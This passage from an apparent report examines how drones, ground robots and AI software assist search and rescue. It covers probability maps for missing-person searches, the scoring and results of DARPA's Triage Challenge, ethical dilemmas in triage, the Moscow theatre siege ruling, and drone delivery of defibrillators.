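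Thermal cameras had confirmed the find in the Snowy Mountains, where it was winter and the hikers were signalling. Such cameras apparently do not work as well in outback conditions. People noticed this and changed the plan. A machine working alone would have needed a way to recognise that its many detections were due to a sensor problem rather than many possible people.

Searchers then turned to daytime photographs. Sci-eye, a small company, adapted software it normally used to count wildlife. Head Topics' *Sci-eyes AI Aerial Search Fails to Locate Missing Gus Lamont* reports that the second set of images alone produced more than 150,000 possible targets, many of them shadows, or rocks beside sticks. The software processed the images in days, but people took about two months to check each set. The company reported 13 objects to the police, and all were false alarms.

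As with gun detectors, almost every alarm will be false when the event is this rare. Here a false alarm only took up a reviewer's time, but two months is far too long if the missing person is alive. The reviewers could have finished sooner by raising the software's threshold, but they might have discarded the one useful picture. A planner searching for a living person might therefore check the strongest detections in the most likely areas first. The probability map could be used to set that order automatically.

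A search that finds no one can still help rule out an area. Information Age reports that police used the aerial imagery to conclude that the boy was not within 5.47 kilometres, a common search distance for children his age, and that they have declared the case a major crime investigation. The higher the probability of detection, the stronger the evidence that a missing person is not in the searched area.

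How much an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that a missing person is in the area depends on the search's chance of detecting him. Suppose planners are 90% sure that he is inside the search area, and a full search finds nobody. If the search had a 95% chance of detecting him, the probability that he is inside falls to 31%. If it had only a 70% chance, the probability is still 73%. Searchers should therefore measure their detection rate on the same ground, for example by hiding clothing there and checking how much of it the software finds. Otherwise, the system can greatly overstate the probability that an area is clear.

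### Ground robots and collapsed buildings

A drone overhead can't see under a porch or into a cellar. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving ground robots the repetitive parts of a search in a town, such as rechecking pavements or the edge of a pond in case the missing person has walked there since the last check. The robots would carry cameras at eye level and free officers for other work. The officers were open to the idea, but they were discussing robots their agencies did not yet have. New York's police tried a ground robot called the K5 on patrol, and it was of limited use.

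Rescuers first used ground robots to look for trapped people after the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001. The robots could get into spaces that were too tight or dangerous for people, but their operators had trouble interpreting the sensor data. In later disaster exercises, operators spent a disproportionate amount of time working out where the robot was and what its camera was pointing at. Automatic navigation and mapping could do some of this work for them. Deciding whether to dig is different, because moving the rubble may bring more of it down on the trapped person or the rescuers.

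Someone also has to watch the video. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses AI to pick out events in footage from several patrol robots. They tested it on 20 staged videos and interviewed nine professionals, who said it reduced their manual work but worried about false alarms and privacy. The events came mostly from crime records, so the study is only indirect evidence about searches, and events would be much harder to detect in footage from a dark, dusty void.

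### When to stop and what to risk

In the example of the wood and the moor, an empty search of the wood followed by an equally thorough and empty search of the moor returns both areas to 50%. Software whose map contained only those two places would start again. A better map includes the possibility that the walker is somewhere else, such as at a friend's house, which becomes more likely with every empty search. The chance of success on the next flight then keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so somebody has to decide when it is too small to continue.

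The map also doesn't show whether the missing person is still alive or what might happen to the rescuers. Suppose that sending a team onto an avalanche slope has a 20% chance of finding a missing skier and a 1% chance of killing a rescuer. If the skier has a 50% chance of being alive, the team has a 10% chance of reaching him alive. If he has only a 2% chance, the map and the 20% stay the same, but the chance of reaching him alive drops to 0.4%, which is less than the risk of killing a rescuer.

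Even with good estimates of survival and danger, the right choice is not obvious. If the skier has a 10% chance of survival and the team faces a 1% risk, some commanders would send the team and others would wait for safer snow. Volunteers may accept a risk that nobody has the right to order them to take. A commander may send them for a smaller chance if the skier is a child, or refuse to risk anyone to recover a body. Software can apply such a policy once someone has chosen it, but choosing it requires a judgment about what people owe each other, which data from more flights cannot settle.

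South Australia Police's *Statement on the search for Gus Lamont* (2025) explains that police scaled back the search after medical experts advised that there was little hope of finding him alive, though they first continued a significant search for three more days. Police no longer expected to rescue him, but they kept looking for evidence. Their *Taskforce Horizon May 2026 update* (2026) describes an eleventh search, along more than 30 kilometres of waterways and creeks, and plans for another aerial survey.

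Predictions that someone is dead can be wrong. Hadi Nazari, a 23-year-old hiker, went missing in the same mountains as the two men the drone found. Searchers found his camera, which held a video of him apologising in Indonesian for getting lost and mentioning drinking water. The Express Tribune reports that the video helped convince the authorities that he was alive, and they intensified the search. Other hikers found him after 13 days near a lake in the national park, according to SBS. An image detector might have spotted the camera on the trail, but a person still had to think of playing the video.

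When the climber Rick Allen went missing on Broad Peak, one of the world's highest mountains, people who assessed the situation decided that he was not coming back. Thirty-six hours after he went missing, a cook noticed something, and a drone that two brothers had brought to film a ski descent spotted him. CBS News' *Drone finds climber presumed dead on world's 12th largest mountain* reports that rescuers brought him back. Such cases are a good reason to review a decision to stop searching when a new clue turns up. They don't show that survival estimates are generally poor, since people remember them because they are unusual.

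Drones make it safer to continue a search. On Monviso they photographed a face where walking was too dangerous, and no rescuer had to go there until the software had found the helmet. A commander could also withdraw people from an avalanche slope and leave drones to search it all night. The drones could choose their own routes, and an error would usually destroy only a drone, provided they kept away from rescue helicopters.

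Rescuers may come to depend too heavily on what the drones can see. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) warns that if people must be visible to a system to be eligible for rescue, disaster response will leave out needs that are hard to measure. A man under thick trees, for example, may produce no alert. A correct probability map would still show his area as largely unsearched, because the chance of detecting him there was low, but a commander who looked only at the alerts might end the search.

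## Deciding which injured people need care first

Searchers who reach a crash or a collapsed building may find more injured people than they can treat. They then need triage, which means sorting people by who needs care first. Part of triage is measurement, such as counting a person's breaths per minute. The rest is choosing who will wait, and perhaps die waiting. A contest that ended in November 2026 tested how well machines can do the measuring. The choice is harder to test because experienced medics disagree about it.

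### A protocol step by step

Many American ambulance crews use START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed in the 1980s. A responder spends less than a minute on each person and gives him a colour:

1. She calls for everyone who can walk to go to a meeting point. They are green, meaning that they can wait longest.
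2. She checks whether the next person is breathing. If he isn't, she repositions his head to open his airway. If he then starts to breathe, he is red and needs care immediately. If he doesn't, he is black, and she moves on.
3. She counts his breaths. More than 30 a minute makes him red.
4. She feels for a pulse at his wrist. If there is none, he is red.
5. She asks him to do something simple, such as squeeze her hand. If he can't, he is red. If he can, he is yellow, which means that he needs treatment but can wait.

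The responder stops at the first check that determines a patient's triage colour, so a man breathing 36 times a minute is tagged red regardless of his pulse. The only treatment she gives during these checks is opening airways and stopping heavy bleeding.

START already includes a choice about whom to save. Someone who collapses in the street and stops breathing would normally get chest compressions, but in a pile-up the same person gets a black tag, because compressions would occupy a responder while others bled to death.

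A colour can also go out of date quickly. In an invented case, a driver has a deep cut in his thigh, under dark trousers. At 10:00 he is breathing 24 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand, so he is yellow. By 10:06 he has lost so much blood that he has no wrist pulse, so he is red. He may become stable enough to wait again if somebody ties a tourniquet at 10:07, but without one he may be dead by 10:15.

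The responder made no mistake at 10:00, but anyone who relied on her tag at 10:10 would leave the patient to die. Responders are supposed to reassess patients, but two medics with 24 patients rarely have time. A machine could keep checking waiting patients while the medics treat someone else.

### Measuring without touching

The main test of such machines is the Triage Challenge, a series of competitions that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Teams sent drones and ground robots among actors and manikins with fake wounds, and their software had to report who was hurt and how badly without any machine touching a casualty.

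RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won in 2026. According to Herschbach (2026), its drones and four-legged robots carried colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. Radar can detect the small movements of a breathing chest, a camera can show a pool of blood or a missing hand, and a microphone can pick up gasping. The team's software combines these observations to infer things that no sensor measures directly, such as how urgently someone needs evacuation.

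A robot has to talk to people to test their alertness. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes one of RoboScout's robot dogs telling a bloodied actor, "Move your arms so I can check if you're mobile." This command serves the same purpose as START's last step. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), a casualty who made no sound after two spoken prompts had no verbal alertness, and one who lay without moving a limb had no motor alertness. A deaf man lying still might meet both definitions, and software that followed them would classify him among the most urgent cases.

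Software also needs precise definitions of conditions that a medic recognises by experience. DARPA defined severe haemorrhage as active bleeding that oozes, squirts or pools, or as blood on at least four regions of the body. The second criterion is a rough substitute, since the blood may be someone else's. Signs of respiratory distress included gasping with the head at an abnormal angle and taking more than 35 breaths a minute.

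A heart rate reading counted as correct if it was within 5 beats a minute of the true figure, and a breathing rate reading if it was within 3 breaths a minute. The organisers got the true figures from the kind of heart monitor that runners wear. A competitor interviewed in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* said these vital signs are easy to calculate in a controlled environment but very difficult to get outdoors without touching the person. Another noted that existing software had been trained on clean recordings.

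Someone who has lost a litre of blood usually has a racing heart, but an actor covered in fake blood has the heart rate of a healthy person lying on the ground. The contest could therefore test whether a robot can detect visible blood and measure a pulse, but not whether it can use the pulse to find hidden bleeding.

A parallel competition partly filled this gap by giving software the records of real trauma patients and asking it to predict who would need a life-saving intervention. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* reports that the leading team in the 2025 results, MSAI, scored 25.87 with expanded health records and 25.53 with vital signs alone. Vital signs seem to contain most of the useful information for that task, if a machine can get them. However, the vital signs in the competition came from hospital data, and a robot standing two metres from a casualty in smoke will get worse readings.

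### From remote control to autonomy

In 2024 teams had 20 to 30 minutes to assess the casualties on each of three courses: a battlefield, a convoy ambush and an airplane crash. They did not have to report where the casualties were. Six of the 11 teams scored zero on at least two courses, including one that scored zero on all three. DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, came first.

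DARPA's *Challenge Event 1* announced that from the second year teams would have to operate with full autonomy and locate casualties accurately. The 2025 courses added smoke, darkness and walking casualties. Under the scoring in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct location earned 5 points. A correct answer on whether a casualty had severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2, and the same scoring applied to breathing trouble. Each of three answers about alertness gained or lost 2 points, and each of four about wounds gained or lost 1. Correct vital signs earned 1 point each, with no penalty for a wrong figure. A perfect report was worth 25 points, and early reports could add up to 8 more.

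The penalty for a wrong answer about bleeding was too small to discourage guessing. A robot that tossed a coin would gain 4 points half the time and lose 2 the other half, for an average gain of 1 point per casualty. Guessing raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above one in three. Missing a haemorrhage also lost 2 points, the same as reporting one that wasn't there, although a missed haemorrhage can kill someone and a false report wastes a medic's time.

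Two courses decided the 2025 ranking, one modelled on a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and the other on a night ambush.

| Team | Night ambush | C-130 course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
| Chiron | 181 | 176 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 110 | 33 | 143 |
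| Robotika | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DART won easily overall but came only fourth in the night ambush. UAS-DTU, from Delhi Technological University, almost won the ambush, where it scored more than twice as high as on the C-130 course. The courses may have had different numbers of casualties, so the drop in DART's score doesn't measure the effect of darkness alone. The change in ranking is more informative, because a rescue service that chose its machine from the C-130 results would have bought the one that came fourth in the ambush. Operating conditions therefore matter as much as an overall score.

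In 2025, DARPA also gave points for detecting a change in a casualty's condition, but only if the team's first assessment had been correct. A robot that classified a bleeding man as stable and corrected the error three minutes later earned no points for the correction, even though it could have saved his life.

### The 2026 final

The final took place at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, from 5 to 13 November 2026. It had two parts, called lanes. The first tested the machines' skills separately in four "gates": finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing them in detail, and measuring vital signs. In the second, the machines worked with human medics.

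DARPA now let team members steer their robots for part of the time, but the software had to find, assess and classify casualties by itself. An operator could not mark a person on a photograph, or confirm or reject a category that the software proposed. This was close to the reverse of most proposals for safe automation, in which the machine does the routine driving and a person approves its judgements. These rules made the contest a good test of unaided machine judgement, at least about facts.

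For quick sorting, the software put each casualty in one of five categories:

- urgent because of bleeding, needing treatment within 5 minutes
- urgent because of the airway or breathing, needing treatment within 10 minutes
- not urgent and able to walk
- not urgent and unable to walk
- dead

A non-urgent casualty was one who could expect to survive at least 25 minutes without treatment. The score for this gate rewarded speed as well as accuracy:

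score = 100 × Σ(*Y* − 0.5*Z*) ÷ (*C* × *T*)

*C* is the number of casualties. DARPA divided the five-minute run into *T* = 60 intervals of five seconds. At each interval, *Y* is the number of casualties correctly sorted so far and *Z* is the number sorted wrongly. A negative total counted as zero.

Suppose a robot reports on all ten casualties after one minute, getting six right and four wrong. The correct reports count for the remaining four-fifths of the run and earn 60 × 0.8 = 48 points. The wrong ones lose 20 × 0.8 = 16, which leaves 32. If the robot had submitted only the six correct reports, it would have scored 48. With five categories, a blind guess is right about one time in five, so guessing no longer raised the score on average.

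Sixty per cent accuracy was enough to be eligible for the prize at this gate, so a winner could missort four people in ten, though that may be a sensible threshold for experimental machines.

The medic lane was closer to a real emergency. Each team's drones went in first, and the medics followed 10 minutes later with the team's map and reports. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a preset time after which nobody could save him, and the team scored if a medic reached him early enough to treat him. The team could also revise its evacuation priorities as often as it liked. DARPA scored the last version against the casualties' condition in the final five minutes, so a team gained by continuing to reassess them, unlike in the gates.

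According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, finding casualties quickly and sorting them quickly each counted for 25% of the basic score. Reaching people in time counted for 20%, while evacuation priorities and choosing the right people for the first vehicles out counted for 15% each. Teams whose machines ran themselves at least 60% of the time got a 15-point bonus.

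Under these weights, the autonomy bonus could have counted for more than reaching additional dying casualties. Suppose eight casualties will die without treatment. A team whose medics reach six of them gets 15 points for doing so, and a team whose medics reach two gets 5. That 10-point gap is smaller than the autonomy bonus, although a hospital buying such a system would presumably care more about how many people the medics reach. In practice, every team in this lane probably earned the bonus, because DARPA required the same 60% in the earlier rounds.

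RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize and DART came second. DARPA lists UAS-DTU as the winner of the separate prize for technical capabilities. RoboScout and DART had one run each in the championship round, so luck may have affected the result, although RoboScout first had to get through several day and night runs. Its win doesn't show what share of the casualties it sorted correctly. RoboScout also won the prize for vital signs, but the threshold was low, since a team only had to measure both heart rate and breathing rate correctly in three casualties.

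The contest's scoring compared the teams with one another, not with medics who had no robots. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said afterwards that the contest had "decisively proven" the superiority of teams of humans and machines. To support that claim, the organisers would need to send similar medics onto the same courses with and without the robots and compare how many casualties they saved.

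The timing also favoured the robots. A casualty with severe bleeding was supposed to need treatment within 5 minutes, yet medics waited 10 minutes to enter. DARPA kept every casualty's condition fixed until the medics entered, but in a real disaster people would go on bleeding during the scan. The scan delays no treatment if the medics are still on the road, as RoboScout's designers intend, but people could die if medics who have already arrived wait for it.

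### What the robots could not do

A few months before the final, RoboScout demonstrated its system in Virginia at a staged 13-vehicle pile-up with about two dozen victims. A Baltimore simulation laboratory that trains Air Force medics staged the crash. Tucker reports that two drones and three robot dogs scanned the scene for 10 minutes while two medics watched coloured pins appear on their tablets. The medics then divided the urgent cases between them and ran in. One medic, James Martin, went to a manikin with a severed arm. He had cut off its clothes and was preparing a tourniquet when blood spurted from its upper thigh.

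Martin said she would have died of the groin wound without immediate care, and he called the remote assessment "game-changing". He may be right that the map got him to her sooner. But he exposed the second wound himself, with scissors, and Tucker doesn't report whether the robots had detected it. The team ran the demonstration itself, Martin works for the university's medical centre, and nobody repeated the exercise without the robots.

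Medics often find hidden bleeding by rolling a casualty over and sweeping their hands along his back. A competitor told Tech Briefs that the robots don't do this, and that such bleeding is among the hardest and most important things for them to detect. DARPA banned the robots from touching casualties, so the contest can't establish whether a robot could learn to do it. The ban was sensible because actors played the casualties. A clumsy robot could also injure someone with a broken spine, so a later trial that allowed touch would have to begin with manikins.

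The lack of touch causes a worse problem in START's second step. When a casualty isn't breathing, the responder opens his airway and classifies him as red if he starts breathing or black if he doesn't. A robot that can't move his head can't tell which category he belongs in. DARPA's software had to classify a casualty as dead if it detected no vital signs and he didn't respond. A man whose tongue is blocking his throat would also meet those criteria, even if he would breathe again once someone tilted his head. A woman under a thick coat might meet them too if the radar missed her breathing.

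A false black pin is probably the most dangerous mistake these systems can make, because it sends medics away from a living person. A medic who responds to a false red pin will see the mistake. One remedy is for the software to report "no signs of life detected" until a person has checked, and only then use a black pin. Medics would lose some time checking people who have died, but they would be less likely to leave a living person without care.

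### Choosing between people

Even perfect measurements would not determine whom a machine should save. In a hypothetical case, a helicopter has one seat left. A 60-year-old man has a 30% chance of surviving if he stays and an 80% chance if he takes the seat. For a nine-year-old girl, the chances are 10% and 40%. If they survive, he can expect to live another 20 years and she can expect another 70.

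| Who gets the seat | Expected survivors | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| The man | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | (0.8 × 20) + (0.1 × 70) = 23 |
| The girl | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | (0.3 × 20) + (0.4 × 70) = 34 |

People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about who should get the seat. A medic who wants to save the most people gives it to the man. One who wants to save the most years of life gives it to the girl, as does one who always takes the person most likely to die without help. Someone who thinks age should make no difference may object to counting years of life at all.

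Better measurement sometimes reduces the disagreement. If a scan showed that the girl had only a 15% chance of surviving with the helicopter, a medic would choose the man whether the aim was to save the most lives or the most years of life. But a medic who puts the worst-off first would still choose her, and no scan could prove that priority wrong.

DARPA's final included a choice of this sort but did not score it. Each team in the medic lane had to fill between 4 and 12 seats on the first evacuation vehicles, and earned points for every seat given to a casualty in the highest priority group, those who were alive but unresponsive. If there were ten such people and six seats, all 210 ways of choosing six of them would earn the same points. This was fair to the competitors, because the organisers had no correct answer to compare them with, but it means that a high score does not show how a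 machine would choose among people with equal claims.

The definition of the top group is a judgement. Some unresponsive people will die even if they get a seat, and giving that seat to someone who is confused but still talking might do more good. Some triage protocols have a category for people who are alive but unlikely to survive with the help available. DARPA's five categories for quick sorting did not include one.

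### Matching an algorithm to a medic

In 2022, DARPA began a separate programme, In the Moment, to study decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Most tests of software compare its answers with correct ones, but these decisions have no agreed answer. The programme's researchers therefore ask whether an algorithm decides as a particular person would.

Researchers first look for attributes that explain why medics choose differently, such as willingness to take risks or depart from protocol. They give medics triage scenarios and use the answers to estimate each medic's attributes. They then adjust an algorithm so that its choices fit a given profile. An algorithm matched to a medic who dislikes risk might choose the patient whom treatment is sure to save, while one matched to a medic more willing to take risks might choose the patient in greater danger.

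The plan was to measure success by asking triage professionals whom they would trust to decide for them, after showing them decisions made by humans, matched algorithms and unmatched algorithms without revealing which was which. Hiding the source is a good precaution, because people might otherwise reject a decision simply because a machine made it.

If medics prefer to delegate to an algorithm that shares their values, that is stronger evidence that they will use it than that its decisions are good. People tend to trust those who think as they do, even when both are wrong. A medic who reads the decisions away from an emergency may also judge them differently from one who has to live with the consequences. Patients' preferences matter too, and a medic's willingness to delegate doesn't reveal them.

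Disagreement among experts was the reason for the programme, but it is also the main objection to it. If two medics would give the last seat to different people, matching the algorithm to one of them makes survival depend on whose profile is loaded. Averaging their profiles may produce a policy that neither would accept. Tech Briefs' film about the Triage Challenge describes such decisions as "highly variable between any two individuals" and gives this as a reason to keep humans involved. The same variability could equally be a reason to use software, which would at least apply one rule to everyone at the scene.

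Consistent triage by software is worth having only if someone with the authority to set the rule has set it. A health service could debate in public whether age should count, write down the answer, and let software apply it when there is no time to think. Patients could then know the rule in advance and challenge it, which they can't do with the instincts of whichever medic arrives. A written rule would still not suit some cases, so a medic at the scene would need the power to depart from it.

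In police incidents, an algorithm that correctly copies a trusted medic's values can still leave the person who needs help most until last. Suppose the man with the knife in the supermarket car park has stabbed a shopper, and an officer has then shot him. He is bleeding faster than she is, and only one medic has arrived. Many people would want to treat the shopper first because he attacked her, and an algorithm matched to a medic who felt that way would send help to her first. But the duty in Principle 5 to get aid quickly to anyone police injure has no exception for people who deserved to be shot.

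## Bringing medical aid to the injured

Once responders have decided whom to help first, someone has to reach that person and treat him. If the police caused the injury, Principle 5(c) makes them responsible for ensuring that he gets aid as early as possible. The work has five steps, and machines are much better at some of them than at others:

1. Make the scene safe. A drone can look for a gunman or a fire before anyone walks in, but it can't take a knife out of someone's hand or search his pockets.
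2. Reach the person. Drones can already fly medical equipment to an address without a pilot steering them.
3. Treat him. A defibrillator can determine by itself whether a heart needs an electric shock, but someone has to stick its pads to the patient's chest.
4. Watch for change. Sensors can follow a patient's breathing and pulse for hours without getting tired, as long as they can get a clear reading.
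5. Hand him over to a hospital. Software can choose a hospital with free beds and send the patient's details ahead, but people usually have to lift him into the vehicle.

Success at one step may achieve nothing if the next one fails. In Moscow in 2002, many people who were alive when they left the building still died, although the authorities had hundreds of ambulance crews available.

### The Moscow theatre siege

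On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre. They planted explosives in the building and placed 18 suicide bombers among the audience. Early on 26 October, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system. When the hostage-takers controlling the explosives had lost consciousness, the forces stormed the building. No bomb went off and more than 730 hostages were freed. But by the end of the year, investigators had counted 129 dead, only a few of them killed by gunshots.

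Survivors and relatives took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the Court accepted the use of force but found the rescue effort inadequate.

The Court found that the authorities had good reason to fear a massacre and could lawfully storm the theatre. The applicants argued that the gas was a lethal weapon used indiscriminately against hostages and hostage-takers. The Court agreed that the gas was dangerous and potentially lethal, but said it was not meant to kill and left the hostages a good chance of surviving if the rescue was efficient. It said it could not evaluate the dose. The justification for using the gas therefore depended partly on the medical response that would follow.

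The Court examined that response more strictly. The authorities had been under great pressure inside the theatre, but they had about two days to prepare the rescue, had some control of the streets outside, and expected many casualties whatever happened. Hospitals freed beds and called in staff, and the government said that 458 ambulance teams received orders to go to the scene. But most of the extra hospital doctors were surgeons, because the planners expected gunshot and blast wounds, and the victims needed toxicologists. Several people testified that the bulldozers and trucks brought to clear rubble got in the ambulances' way.

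Most of the medics learned about the gas from colleagues or worked it out from the victims' symptoms. The Court accepted that the security service might have kept the plan secret to prevent a leak, but could not see why nobody told the medics just before or immediately after the gas was released. The mass evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes later, and in the meantime most of the unconscious hostages kept breathing the gas.

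Outside, rescuers laid most of the victims on their backs, which made them more likely to choke on vomit or a swollen tongue. Many witnesses described a shortage of naloxone, an opioid-reversing drug that most of the doctors considered the main antidote. About 60 of those who died had no trace of treatment when they reached hospital. Nobody appears to have marked the victims who had received an injection, so some may have had two. One bus carried 22 people in a critical condition with a single paramedic. City Hospital No. 13 received 213 victims within half an hour, while the hospital 20 metres from the theatre admitted far fewer than planned.

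The Court held that Russia had violated the right to life because it had prepared the rescue badly, although the Court could not establish which failure had killed any particular hostage and acknowledged that some disorder was unavoidable. Because the Court derived the duty to provide aid from a binding treaty, the duty has a firmer legal basis, at least in Europe, than the Basic Principles alone give it. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, about the Beslan school siege, the Court again discussed the planning of "a police and rescue operation" as a single task. Amnesty International's guidelines on applying the Basic Principles, *Use of Force* (2015), likewise list medical attention under precaution, alongside equipment and the choice of time and place.

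Akkuş cites the *Finogenov* ruling on the gas as evidence that courts may treat less lethal weapons more leniently than bombs. The ruling on the rescue matters at least as much for armed machines. The Court held that the more predictable a danger is, the greater the obligation to protect people from it. A police force that buys a robot armed with electric-shock darts knows which injuries the darts cause and has months to arrange treatment.

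Software could have done some of the work that went wrong in Moscow, such as recording each injection and directing the buses to hospitals with room. If a machine had released the gas, it could also have sent every medic the name of the gas and the time of release, more than an hour before most of the victims came out. But the officials who kept this information from the doctors would probably have turned off the message too.

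### The Swedish defibrillator drones

Drones have the best record at the second step, reaching the person. Most of the research concerns delivering automated external defibrillators, portable devices that check the heart's rhythm, give spoken instructions and deliver a shock if one would help. About 90% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital die. If a bystander gives chest compressions and a shock within three to five minutes, survival can reach 50% to 70%, but ambulances often take longer than that.

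*Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2023) describes five drones stationed in western Sweden, covering about 200,000 people. When a dispatch centre classified an emergency call as a suspected cardiac arrest, the system automatically alerted a drone pilot. The pilot got verbal approval from air traffic control, and the drone flew to the address by itself while the pilot monitored it. The pilot then chose a spot on the ground and winched the defibrillator down from 30 metres. An ambulance always set out as well.

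| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Suspected cardiac arrests in the study areas | 211 |
| Drone took off | 72 |
| Drone delivered a defibrillator | 58 |
| Arrival times available for both drone and ambulance | 55 |
| Defibrillator arrived before the ambulance | 37 |
| Of those, cardiac arrests that ambulance crews treated | 18 |
| Bystander attached the defibrillator before the ambulance came | 6 |
| Defibrillator gave a shock | 2 |
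| Patient alive after 30 days | 1 |

When a drone arrived before the ambulance, its median lead was 3 minutes 14 seconds. The drones injured nobody and put 91% of the defibrillators within 15 metres of the patient or the building.

Drones beat the ambulance in 67% of the 55 deliveries with arrival times for both, or about 18% of all 211 alerts. Only about one alert in 35 ended with a defibrillator attached to a patient before the ambulance came. In 139 alerts, the drone never took off. Bad weather accounted for 26% of these, closed air traffic control for 22%, cancellation by the dispatch centre for 19%, no-delivery zones such as high-rise buildings for 17%, technical faults for 11%, and darkness for 5%.

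Engineers can ease some of these operating limits. New software and lights allowed the drones to fly in the dark from October 2021. They still could not fly in rain or in winds above 8 metres a second, so a service that relied on them would be least dependable in bad weather, when ambulances may also be slow. In Sweden, the drones were sent in addition to an ambulance, so patients lost little when a flight failed.

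*Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 and found only one documented case in which a patient survived after a shock from a drone-delivered defibrillator, leaving hospital with good brain function. The case shows that the whole sequence, from drone delivery to survival, can work, though the patient might also have survived with the ambulance alone. Fourteen of the 18 studies reviewed were simulations. The evidence that drones can deliver defibrillators quickly is therefore fairly good, but it is much too thin to show how many lives they save.

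The benefit also depends on how quickly the ambulance comes. In a Danish trial that Cheng and colleagues describe, drones completed all 16 deliveries in a city, but their median arrival time was 4 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 25 seconds for ambulances. *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* (2026) summarises a computer model of the Stockholm region in which drones arrived first in 32% of urban cases and saved an average of 1.5 minutes, compared with 93% and 19 minutes in rural cases. Adding defibrillators might therefore bring little benefit to a police force with drones on city rooftops but a lot to a rural one.

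### Someone has to open the box

When a drone delivers a defibrillator outside the home of someone in cardiac arrest, somebody has to go out, find it, bring it in, bare the patient's chest and attach the pads. In *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators*, Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2026) listened to the emergency calls to find out why this so often failed to happen.

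A later study covered 123 cases between 2020 and 2023 in which a drone delivered a defibrillator before the ambulance arrived. These include flights from the earlier study, so the two sets of results can't be added. In 61 cases nobody gave chest compressions, because the patient showed signs of life or seemed to be dead, or the people there were reluctant. In 30 of the other 62, dispatchers told a bystander to fetch the defibrillator. Bystanders attached it to 26 patients, and it shocked four. The study did not measure survival.

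The number of people at the scene made the biggest difference. In 77% of the cases where the dispatcher told someone to fetch the device, more than one bystander was present. A lone bystander has to stop chest compressions to get it, and Schierbeck and colleagues say it is unclear whether they should. The dispatch centre's instructions left the decision to the dispatcher in each case. In a 2019 simulation described in *Application of Technology in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2023), pairs delivered the first shock sooner than people working alone.

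Among the cases where the dispatcher did not tell anyone to fetch the defibrillator, the caller was too distraught in 16%, the caller was unwilling in 16%, the call ended early in 16%, and language was a barrier in 9%. A faster drone would not help with any of these problems, although machine translation might help with the language barrier.

Training the dispatchers seems to have helped. In June 2022, the centre introduced a 20-minute online course, a practice defibrillator, written prompts and an app that showed where the drone had left the device. The share of patients with a defibrillator attached then rose from 6 of 22 (27%) to 20 of 40 (50%). Chance may explain some of the increase because the groups are small, and press coverage had also made the project better known. Two patients received a shock in each period. A defibrillator shocks only certain heart rhythms, so attaching more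 devices doesn't guarantee more shocks.

Drones appear to solve a problem in getting defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest. *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response* (2025) reports that bystanders use a defibrillator in only about 5% to 10% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and that few people know where to find the nearest one. Two earlier studies in Sweden and Denmark found that dispatchers sent callers to a public defibrillator in 4% and 2.3% of cases, even when there was one within 100 metres. When a drone had delivered a defibrillator 10 to 30 metres away, dispatchers sent callers to it in 48% of the cases where someone was giving compressions.

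### Naloxone by drone

Drones could also carry naloxone. Opioids can slow a person's breathing until it stops, and naloxone temporarily blocks their effect. It comes as a nasal spray, which is easier for an untrained person to use than a defibrillator, and it does little harm to someone who has not taken opioids. Sending a drone to the wrong patient would therefore waste a flight but would be unlikely to injure anyone.

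The evidence for delivering nasal naloxone by drone is much weaker than for defibrillators. *New frontiers for unmanned aerial vehicles in planetary health research* (2026) describes the naloxone research as more limited and only just beginning. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* (2026) counts 72 of its 168 studies as research on defibrillator drones, which makes that the most mature part of the field. The Swedish times may not hold for naloxone, because people who overdose may be in different places from people in cardiac arrest, and a friend who has also taken drugs may be slow to call for help.

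Someone else also has to give the naloxone, because a person who has stopped breathing can't use the spray himself, and many people who overdose are alone. The drug may wear off before the opioid does, so a person or machine has to keep monitoring him after he wakes up. A sensor might do this well, because it could count his breaths and alert the ambulance if they slowed again, whereas a friend might assume the danger had passed.

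### Machines that touch the patient

Treatment by machine is most advanced for chest compressions. Ambulance crews already use mechanical devices that press on the patient's chest with a piston or band at a steady rate and depth. But a crew still has to lift the patient, position the device correctly and keep the interruption to compressions short. In LINC and PARAMEDIC, two large randomised trials of the 2010s, patients treated with a device were no more likely to survive than those who received compressions by hand.

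Chest-compression devices are most useful when there are too few rescuers or when giving compressions by hand is dangerous, as in a moving ambulance. On the Moscow bus, the lone paramedic could have given compressions to only one of the 22 patients at a time, and she had no device. She would have had to fit one herself, but it could then have continued compressions on that patient while she cleared another's airway.

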